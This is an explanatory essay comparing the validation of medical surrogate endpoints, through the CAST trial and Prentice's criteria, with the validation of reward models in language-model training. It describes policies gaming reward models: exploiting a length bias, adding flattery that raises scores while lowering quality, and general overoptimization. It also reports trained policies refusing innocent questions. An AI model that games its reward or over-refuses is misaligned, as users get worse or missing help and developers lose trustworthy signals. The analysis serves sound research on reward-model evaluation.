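# Surrogate endpoint validation and reward model validation compared

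## Surrogate endpoints and reward models: what each stands in for

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because that outcome is slow, rare or costly to observe. Tumour shrinkage may stand in for survival in a cancer trial, and a blood-cell count for the onset of AIDS. A reward model plays a similar role in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. It scores each response, and developers use the score in place of a person's judgment. Medical statisticians have studied since the late 1980s what evidence a trial needs before it can rely on a surrogate. Developers of reward models mostly rely on held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model agrees with human labels on pairs of responses that were kept out of its training. The medical work helps show how much held-out accuracy can establish once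 a developer trains a language model to earn a high score.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Ventricular premature beats are extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Heart attack survivors who have them run a higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats and hoped this would save lives. BioLINCC's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the trial's entry in the data repository of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes how investigators tested that hope starting in 1987.

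Patients qualified if a portable heart recording of at least 18 hours showed six or more extra beats an hour and their hearts pumped less strongly than normal. Doctors then gave each patient a drug openly and monitored its effect on the recording. Only patients who tolerated a drug, and whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent, entered the main trial. They were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) lists death from arrhythmia as the primary endpoint and death from any cause as a secondary endpoint.

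The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients recruited by 30 March 1989. In 1,727 of them, one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) had suppressed the arrhythmia. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 percent), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final analysis, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. Moricizine continued into a second trial, which also ended early because of excess deaths.

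The failure occurred even though the drugs clearly suppressed extra beats in the patients admitted, as the entry rule required. The link between extra beats and death was also real, but it came from comparing patients with one another. It did not establish what would happen to a patient when a drug suppressed the beats.

### Endpoints, treatments and effects

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary for regulators and researchers, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". It grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. A validated surrogate has clinical data that strongly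 support the claim that an effect on it predicts a particular clinical benefit. By these later definitions, suppression of extra beats was at best a reasonably likely surrogate when the trial began.

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) supplies the notation. T is the true endpoint, the outcome of interest. S is the surrogate endpoint, and Z is the treatment, coded 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo. Because Z is assigned at random, the two groups differ systematically only in what they receive, so the difference between their average values of T estimates the treatment effect on T. In the arrhythmia trial, this effect was between four and five extra deaths per hundred patients. The difference between their average values of S likewise estimates the treatment effect on S. The validity of a surrogate concerns how these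 two effects are related, which is different from how S and T are associated across patients.

The definition that Buyse and Molenberghs use, from the statistician Ross Prentice, contains all three letters. They conclude that S is a surrogate for T only with respect to a specific treatment, unless S and T are the same quantity in different units. Validating a laboratory value for one drug therefore does not validate it for another. Refutations also should not be extended beyond what was tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current role, objects that readers extended the trial's result from heart-attack survivors to people with other heart disease, for whom the trial had no direct data.

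### From preference pairs to a reward score

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, so that its responses receive higher reward. The method is now one part of a longer training process. Developers can often check answers in mathematics or code directly, without a reward model, but they can't check tone or helpfulness this way. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

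A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a person's label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the rater prefers, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source.

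To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Training looks for the scores under which the observed labels are most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

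−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair adds about 0.31 to the sum behind this average if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly influence the fit most. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

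The formula uses only differences in score, and Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can identify nothing else. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing alone and is not comparable with a 4 on another prompt. The treatment effect on S is the difference in average score between two language models that answer the same prompts, and it is unaffected by these constants because they cancel.

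### Training and selecting against the score

A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The last step of the pipeline looks for a policy π with high average reward that stays near a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this step:

maximize over π: average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would seldom produce. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

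If the policy can take any form, the problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, this solution favours the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 to 1 when τ = 1 and by about 55 to 1 when τ = 0.25. At a given τ, the multiplier depends only on the score, so a response that scores high because it is correct gains by the same factor as one that gets the same score because the reward model overrates confident prose.

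Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use this reweighting as their model of gentle optimization in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Real training only approximates it. When they trained a model on preferences and scored it with a separate, frozen reward model, the gain was about half what the ideal reweighting would give at the same KL distance.

Best-of-n selection also raises reward model scores, but without any training. The developer samples n responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, this is the same as using the original policy. With n = 16 and no ties, the chosen response is on average at about the 94th percentile of scores for the policy's responses to that prompt. Raising n selects more strongly for high scores, much as lowering τ does in training.

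Training of this kind is current practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training language models, includes a stage of reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. This stage comes last because a learned reward is especially open to gaming, and starting late shortens the time the model is optimized against it. *Rufus-Air* also tracked the reward on a separate set of prompts during the run. This can show whether gains in score carry over to new prompts, but it still measures only S.

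### The two vocabularies side by side

The closest published application of the medical ideas comes from Spotify. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company may release a change to a language-model product based on automated evaluation alone, without an experiment on users. Each product change plays the role of a trial, with one effect on the evaluation score and another on user behavior. Two other papers draw on the same theory. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) treats the scores of language-model judges as surrogate metrics that need calibration, and *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats model-generated answers as surrogates for those of human participants in an experiment. All three are about evaluating systems or treatments. Applying the theory to a reward model that a policy trains against goes further, and the last column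 of the table shows which parts of that extension have published support and which rest on analogy.

| Role | Arrhythmia trial | Reward model | Footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A prompt with a response | Analogy |
| Treatment (Z) | Encainide or flecainide against placebo | Trained policy against starting policy | Analogy, from product changes in Schultzberg |
| Surrogate endpoint (S) | Extra ventricular beats | Reward score | Liu and colleagues call the reward model a "surrogate objective" |
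| True endpoint (T) | Death | Real quality or benefit of the response | Choi and colleagues, with averaged human ratings as T |
| Trial | One randomized comparison | One comparison of two policies on the same prompts | Analogy, from product changes in Schultzberg |
| Effects on S and T | Differences between the groups | Differences in average score and average quality | Analogy, from evaluation and user effects in Schultzberg |

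The mapping is easier for reward models in one respect, because two policies can answer the same prompts. A developer can therefore compare them pair by pair and repeat the comparison for many policies at modest cost. In a drug trial, a patient takes either the drug or the placebo, and nobody observes what the other would have done. People can also rate the same responses that the reward model has scored. This is not possible in Schultzberg's product setting, where the evaluation scores outputs but the outcome is user behaviour.

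The comparison is weakest in how the treatment is developed. Chemists and physicians rarely develop a drug by optimizing the biomarker directly. The arrhythmia trial did involve some selection on the surrogate. A pilot study compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, partly to find drugs that suppressed extra beats, and the entry rule then selected patients by the same measurement. But the pilot study chose among a few existing drugs. Policy training uses the score for every update, over thousands of responses, and whatever raises the score becomes more frequent whether or not it helps anyone. The nearest medical equivalent would be a laboratory that redesigned a molecule after each heart recording, using only that recording as a guide.

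The preference pairs a developer holds before training cover responses from earlier policies. Training moves the policy toward the top of the score's range, where such pairs may be few. Choi and colleagues show that two scores can correlate equally well with human ratings overall and still yield different gains, because selection draws on the high-scoring region while the correlation averages over the whole range. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* describes a related limit for simulated participants, which is that nobody can verify that they are valid surrogates for a truly novel treatment. A newly trained policy is also a novel treatment until someone measures T on its responses.

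The comparison is also weaker for the true endpoint, T. Two doctors will count deaths the same way, but the quality of a response can't be observed so unambiguously, and the ratings that researchers use for T are human judgments that contain errors.

### Two questions about surrogacy

Reward models raise two questions of surrogacy, and a good answer to one does not answer the other. The surrogacy of the reward score concerns whether, for a fixed reward model, true quality rises when a policy change raises the average score. Here S is the score, T is true quality, and Z is the policy change. The surrogacy of the accuracy benchmark concerns whether reward models with higher held-out accuracy yield better policies when one policy is trained against each. Here S is the accuracy figure, T is the quality of the trained policy, and Z is the replacement of one reward model by another.

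Suppose reward model A matches the labels on 80 of 100 held-out pairs, and its 20 errors all favour the longer response. Reward model B matches the labels on 75, and its errors follow no pattern. A has the higher benchmark accuracy, but B may well produce the better policy, because a policy trained against A can exploit its consistent mistake. Conversely, accuracy might rank ten reward models perfectly by the quality of the policies they produce, even though all ten scores diverge from true quality under hard enough training, a failure known as overoptimization.

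Schultzberg distinguishes four validity claims for an evaluation: agreement with people on single outputs, agreement on the ranking of whole systems, surrogacy within a trial, and surrogacy across trials. Held-out accuracy is evidence for the first claim. The claim that the reward score is a surrogate across many policy changes is of the fourth kind. The list does not include the surrogacy of the accuracy benchmark, which arises only when the evaluator is also used for training.

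*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers early evidence on this second question. It studies generative reward models, which are language models prompted to deliver a verdict. In one experiment, researchers trained policies against successive versions of the same judge, and the version most accurate on fixed data did not necessarily produce the strongest policy. Another experiment compared a judge trained for the task with an off-the-shelf model of equal size, with both reasoning before they gave a verdict. The policy trained against the first judge peaked at 803 on the paper's "Gold" Elo rating, its measure of policy quality, but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. Which judge was better to train against therefore depended on when training stopped.

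## What held-out preference accuracy measures

Held-out accuracy is a probability. Someone draws a prompt x and two responses from a fixed source, along with a label that marks one response, y₊, as better than the other, y₋. The accuracy of a reward model r is then

accuracy = P(r(x, y₊) > r(x, y₋)).

Held-out preference accuracy depends not only on the reward model but also on the test set's prompts, the policies that wrote the responses, and who or what supplied the labels. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran one of their own reward models on several public test sets. It ordered 85.9 percent of pairs correctly on one set and 62.9 percent on another, which consisted of human preferences from a chatbot comparison site. A coin flip would score 50 percent on both. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a benchmark's prompts was a much poorer guide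 to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

### From a random split to public benchmarks

The simplest source of test pairs is the developer's own data. A developer with 20,000 preference pairs might set aside 1,000 at random, fit the reward model to the rest, and count how many of the 1,000 it orders correctly. If it orders 750 correctly, its accuracy is 75%, with a margin of about 2.7 percentage points either way from sampling error alone. This result shows that the reward model has learned a pattern and not just memorized examples. But because the test pairs share their prompts, policies and raters with the training pairs, it is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of prompts or responses.

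*RewardBench* (2024) gave developers a common test set of preference pairs on chat, reasoning and safety. The labels come from human judgments or a strong language model such as GPT-4, according to *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025). In their announcement of the benchmark, Pyatkin, Miranda and colleagues describe rejected responses that were deliberately altered to look polished but answer the wrong prompt. Reward models soon did well on the benchmark. The five that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) selected as strong scored between 83.2 and 95.0.

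RewardBench 2 is harder. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts come from real chatbot conversations and were previously unpublished, which lowers the risk that a reward model was trained on them. Most items offer one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25 percent on those items. This format lowers scores even when the reward model is no worse. A model that ranks the correct response above each incorrect one 90 percent of the time will rank it above all three between 70 and 90 percent of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

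The benchmark has six domains, and Malik and colleagues settled the right answer differently in each:

| Domain | Prompts | How the correct response was settled |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
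| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | Incorrect responses answered a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand |

Malik and colleagues chose correctness over preference because preferences are subjective. The true endpoint behind most of these labels is therefore whether a response is correct, which is narrower than whether it is good. The final score averages the six domains equally, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. The top entry in their results, a version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that *Rufus-Air* used for training, averaged 84.1 but scored 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instructions.

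Both generations remain in use in 2026. *RightDiff* (2026) reports results on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length mislead a reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 and several other benchmarks, including a set of 16,038 human-preference pairs. Specialized benchmarks have followed the same design. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses pairwise accuracy as its main measure, and shows each pair to generative reward models in both orders because these models can favour a response for its position. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the response that suits a particular user, and no model tested passed 76 percent in any domain. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise and best-of-n accuracy, and adds a measure of ranking consistency.

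### The effect of wrong labels

Labels contain mistakes, and these change the accuracy a developer observes. Suppose the reward model orders a share a of the pairs correctly, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. The reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.25, a perfect reward model shows 75 percent and a 90 percent model shows 70.

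| True accuracy | Observed, e = 0.05 | Observed, e = 0.15 | Observed, e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Noise also narrows the gap between reward models' measured accuracies. At e = 0.25, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5, and a developer needs at least four times as many labelled pairs to detect it.

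Estimates of e are rough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2. We can also estimate e from how often raters agree. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites a dataset in which two raters agreed 73 percent of the time on whether a summary was faithful to its source article. If each rater errs independently with probability e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), which gives an e of about 0.16. These were yes-or-no judgments of summaries, so the rate for preference pairs may differ.

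The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this by adding random noise to the true difference before assigning the label. Assuming independence can produce a large error in the estimated accuracy. Suppose half the pairs are clear and half are close, and labels are wrong for 5 percent of the clear pairs and 45 percent of the close ones. The average error rate is 25 percent. A reward model that is perfect on the clear pairs and guesses on the close ones has a true accuracy of 75 percent and an observed accuracy of 72.5 percent. A developer who applied the formula with e = 0.25 would infer a true accuracy of 95 percent.

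The reward model may also share the raters' mistakes, which is a separate problem from whether their labels track benefit. Gehrmann gave several language models the same summary task. They were right 70 to 74 percent of the time, yet two of them agreed with each other on 89 percent of cases. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 60 percent. A reward model can likewise gain held-out accuracy by copying a shared bias when the same raters supply both the training and test labels.

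Scores can bunch together for reasons other than noise. Nine of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on human-preference labels. Noise would produce that pattern, but the same nine models covered a similarly narrow range, 57.5 to 61.6, on a test whose answers are objectively right or wrong.

### What the figure leaves out

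Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. Suppose one reward model scores three responses to a prompt 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 6. Their accuracy is identical, but under the ideal reweighting with τ = 1, the first model favours the highest-scoring response over the next by a factor of 2.7, and the second by a factor of about 148. If those two responses are about equally good, the second model pushes the policy strongly towards one of them for no benefit. The labels usually cannot reveal this either, since, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes, a binary label does not record how strong the preference was.

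The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 addresses part of this problem. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. Gehrmann criticizes RewardBench 2 for ignoring calibration, meaning whether the sizes of the scores carry the right information. This criticism is fair for the other five domains, but Ties does test the size of score differences. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model in the published results scored 96.0 on the Focus domain but only 67.7 on Ties.

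Accuracy also doesn't measure the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores. This offset cancels in policy training, but it matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only responses that score above 3 as training data. The developer would then keep nearly all responses, good or bad, to prompts with a high offset.

The most serious limitation of held-out accuracy is that it doesn't cover responses that nobody sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. Liu and colleagues also conclude that held-out accuracy cannot guarantee a good result after optimization. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model overrates, so that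 it scores 2 points above all the others. A random test set will contain so few of these responses that they will barely affect accuracy. With τ = 0.25, the ideal reweighting multiplies their share relative to the rest by e⁸, or about 3,000, so they make up about three quarters of the policy's output.

### An association between individual responses

In medical terms, held-out accuracy is an individual-level association. *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint*, a study of a tuberculosis trial, gives the usual measure of this association as corr(S, T | Z), the correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint after allowing for treatment. Accuracy similarly compares individual responses to the same prompt, measuring how often the one with the higher score also has the higher quality.

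Preference accuracy can be converted into a correlation between the reward model's score and response quality. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, they rank two randomly drawn responses in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. If the preference labels also contain no errors, an accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, and 90 percent to about 0.95. The formula is a standard result in statistics, but its use for reward models is an analogy.

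Research on automatic text evaluation makes a similar distinction between segment-level performance (whether a metric ranks individual outputs correctly) and system-level performance (whether it ranks whole systems correctly). Good performance at one level does not guarantee good performance at the other. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, although fewer than 10 percent of citations cross between the two fields. To show what the fields lose by this separation, he ran a 2022 translation metric on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark. It beat much larger language models on English-to-Chinese translation, 86 percent to 80, but did clearly worse on Chinese-to-English, 59 percent to 77.

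A benchmark like RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the best response to a single prompt. It doesn't compare the average scores of two systems, so Gehrmann's own definitions suggest that benchmark accuracy is further from the system level than he places it. The distinction matters because changing the policy means changing the system. In medicine, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that candidate surrogates usually pass validation at the level of individual patients but less often at the level of treatment effects.

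### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that this problem can remain even if S predicts T perfectly within each group of a trial. In its hypothetical trial, on a graph with S on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical, the patients in each group lie on a straight line, but the line can differ between the control and experimental groups. If the experimental group's line is steeper, the treatment can lower the average of S and still raise the average of T.

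Their example uses adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. S is whether a person has an adenoma and T is whether the person develops colorectal cancer. Trials had shown that aspirin reduces adenomas. Baker and Kramer object to inferring from this that it reduces cancer, because some adenomas are dangerous and others harmless, and a drug might mainly prevent the harmless ones. Suppose that 40 percent of the control group have adenomas, a tenth of them dangerous, and 30 percent of the treated group do, a fifth of them dangerous. If half of all dangerous adenomas become cancer, the cancer rate is 2 percent in the control group and 3 percent in the treated group. These numbers are invented, but Baker and Kramer point to a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, where fewer men on the drug had prostate cancer but a larger share of them had the high-grade form. The trial illustrates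 how the lines can differ, but it did not show that the drug increased deaths.

Baker and Kramer identify two cases in which the inference is valid. In the first, the two lines coincide, which is the main condition Prentice proposed. In the second, investigators can predict both lines from earlier studies, which Baker and Kramer consider rare because each new treatment is likely to have its own line.

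An analogous argument applies to reward models. Suppose that the reward score equals true quality for every response from the starting policy. Training then teaches the policy to open each response with flattery, which raises the score by 3 points and lowers quality by 1. If average quality was 5, the average score rises from 5 to 8 while average quality falls to 4. Held-out accuracy is 100 percent on pairs from the starting policy. It is the same on pairs from the trained policy, because the flattery shifts all of that policy's responses equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the trained policy would therefore not reveal the error, which would show up only in pairs with one response from each policy.

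### Test sets that mix many models

Existing benchmarks may already contain such mixed pairs, which would help detect some reward model biases. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 models from several developers. If one of them flatters and another does not, a reward model that overrates flattery will lose accuracy. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that each type of reward model slightly favoured text from its own base model's family. A test set with responses from only one model could not have revealed this.

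However, the mixing is incomplete. In the precise-instructions domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, because Malik and colleagues wanted to hold general quality constant. More importantly, a fixed set of models cannot include the policy that a developer will later train against the reward model under test. That policy will develop habits that the reward model overrates, and the models in the set, whose habits come from their own training, will share them only by chance.

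*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness began to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second reward model, not used in training, penalized them. The fault did not appear on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusal was correct.

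RewardBench 2 might well miss a fault of this kind. In its Safety domain, the correct response to every prompt declines the request, and the three incorrect responses comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score perfectly there. The other domains would reveal the fault only if their incorrect responses included a refusal. Malik and colleagues conclude, partly from policies they trained, that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training.

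A developer can close this gap by asking people to compare responses from the starting policy with responses from the trained one. But the share of pairs in which people prefer the trained policy's response directly estimates the treatment effect on T, so the developer no longer needs the surrogate to learn whether that policy improved.

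## Prentice's criteria and the requirement that the surrogate capture the whole effect

Ross Prentice worked out when a clinical trial can rely on a surrogate instead of measuring T. Statisticians in the late 1980s often described a surrogate as a measurement that correlates with the true endpoint well enough to replace it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a stricter standard, under which a surrogate gives clear information about how treatments differ in their effect on T. He called S a surrogate for T if a test of the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on S is also a valid test of the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on T. In short:

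Z has no effect on the distribution of S ⇔ Z has no effect on the distribution of T.

The definition covers only whether an effect exists, not its size or direction. Prentice considered also requiring the surrogate to predict the size of the effect on T, but judged that a qualitative requirement would be much easier to apply.

### The four working criteria

Checking the definition directly would take many trials, because S and T would have to agree in each of them on whether the treatment had an effect. Buyse and Molenberghs set out four criteria, derived from Prentice's paper, that a single trial can examine:

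1. Treatment affects T.
2. Treatment affects S.
3. Prediction: S carries information about T.
4. Full capture: once we know S, the treatment carries no further information about T, so P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Full capture is the most demanding of Prentice's criteria. In the arrhythmia trial, it would mean that two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats have the same risk of death, even if one takes flecainide and the other a placebo.

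When S has only two values, full capture and prediction together give Prentice's definition. Let S and T each be 0 or 1, and write s(z) for the share of patients in group z with S = 1. The chance of T = 1 in group z is an average over the two values of S:

P(T = 1 | Z = z) = P(T = 1 | S = 0, Z = z) · (1 − s(z)) + P(T = 1 | S = 1, Z = z) · s(z).

Under full capture, the two conditional probabilities on the right do not depend on z. Call them q₀ and q₁. Then

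P(T = 1 | Z = z) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) · s(z).

Subtracting the control group's value from the treated group's value gives

effect on T = (q₁ − q₀) × effect on S.

If the treatment has no effect on S, the right-hand side is zero and so is the effect on T. The reverse, that an effect on S always comes with an effect on T, holds exactly when q₁ and q₀ differ, which is the prediction criterion. The same steps work for a T with more than two values if we replace the probability of T = 1 with the whole distribution of T.

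The formula also shows what went wrong with the arrhythmia drugs. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die, so q₁ − q₀ was positive, and the drugs reduced the beats. If the extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect on survival, deaths should have fallen. They rose, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way the heart recording did not register.

### Surrogates with more than two values

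The derivation breaks down once S has three categories. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a trial with 500 imaginary patients in each group:

| Category of S | Share of control group | Share of treated group | Chance of T = 1, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 80% |

Full capture holds, since the last column is the same for both groups. S predicts T, and the treatment changes S substantially, but 280 patients in each group, or 56 percent, have T = 1. The treatment moves 40 percent of patients out of the middle category, half of them up and half down, and the effects of these two movements on T cancel out.

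Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, considers what someone relying on the surrogate needs to know, which is how far an improvement in S implies an improvement in T. Full capture alone supports only the inference from no effect on S to no effect on T. When a trial reports success on a surrogate, inferring an effect on T from the effect on S requires more than full capture.

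Prentice had noticed this gap and excluded treatments whose effects on S cancel exactly in their effect on T. He expected this restriction to do little harm in most cases, although he wanted investigators to justify it from what they know about how T depends on S. Exact cancellation would require a coincidence, but a reversal would not. Suppose T = 1 means recovery, the chances of recovery in the three categories are 10, 50 and 60 percent, and the treatment leaves 25, 20 and 55 percent of patients in them. The average of S rises from 1.2 to 1.3, while recovery falls from 49 percent to 45.5 percent. This happens even though full capture holds and a higher category always means a better chance of recovery. The average is misleading because the step from 0 to 1 raises the chance of recovery much more than the step from 1 to 2. Reward scores are open to the same problem because they take many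 values and developers usually compare policies by their average score.

### The macular degeneration trial

Buyse and Molenberghs apply the criteria to a trial of interferon-α in age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. They compare 87 patients on the highest dose with 103 on placebo. Patients read letters from a chart with five letters to a line, and a line counted as read if they got at least four letters right. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines after one year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months.

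| Outcome | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 (two lines lost at six months) | 38 of 103 (36.9%) | 47 of 87 (54.0%) |
| T = 1 (three lines lost at one year) | 39 of 103 (37.9%) | 47 of 87 (54.0%) |
| T = 1 among patients with S = 0 | 9 of 65 (13.8%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| T = 1 among patients with S = 1 | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 38 of 47 (80.9%) |

They measure each relationship with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another and equals 1 when there is no difference. Interferon made patients' sight worse, with an odds ratio of 2.01 for its effect on S (P = 0.018) and 1.93 for its effect on T (P = 0.026). The odds ratio between S and T was 19.33 (P < 0.001), so early loss of vision was a strong sign of later loss. The data meet the first three criteria.

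Buyse and Molenberghs tested full capture by estimating the effect of treatment on T again, comparing patients with the same value of S. The odds ratio fell to 1.44 (P = 0.34). An investigator who treats the fourth criterion as a significance test would conclude that the surrogate had passed.

That conclusion would be wrong, because a non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with no remaining effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 0.7 to 3.0. It includes both 1, which would mean that S captures the whole effect, and 1.93, the odds ratio before adjustment.

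Used this way, the test also favours small trials. The first three criteria require significant results, which are easier to get with more patients, but the fourth requires a non-significant result, which is easier to get with fewer. An investigator could make the fourth criterion harder for small trials to meet by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie close to 1, say between 0.8 and 1.25. With data like these, that would take about 2,100 patients even if the estimate were exactly 1, and this was a favourable case because S and T were the same measurement taken six months apart.

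Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that the fourth criterion can reject a poor surrogate but cannot validate a good one. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, had already recast the criterion as the question of whether adjusting for S reduces the treatment effect to zero. This led to the proportion explained, which measures the share of the effect that disappears after adjustment.

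Another objection is to the criterion itself. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* (2000) discusses a calculation in which a trial gets nearly three times as much information about a treatment's effect on mortality from predictors of mortality as from observed deaths. The paper accepts the mathematics but calls the strategy behind it flawed, and attributes the flaw to the Prentice criterion. Under full capture, the treatment has no bearing on which of two patients with the same S dies, so observing the deaths only adds noise. All the extra precision comes from assuming full capture and can't be relied on if that assumption is false.

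### The criteria for a reward score

The four criteria carry over to a reward score by analogy. Prentice had clinical trials in mind and never discussed a surrogate that someone optimizes.

| Criterion | For a reward score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects T | The two policies differ in true quality | Quality labels on responses from both |
| Treatment affects S | The two policies differ in score | Scores alone |
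| Prediction | Responses with higher scores tend to be better | Quality labels on any set of scored responses |
| Full capture | Responses with equal scores are equally good, whichever policy wrote them | Quality labels on responses from both policies, compared at equal scores |

Training against the score almost guarantees that the second criterion is met. Held-out accuracy is evidence only about prediction, because it is calculated without regard to which policy wrote each response.

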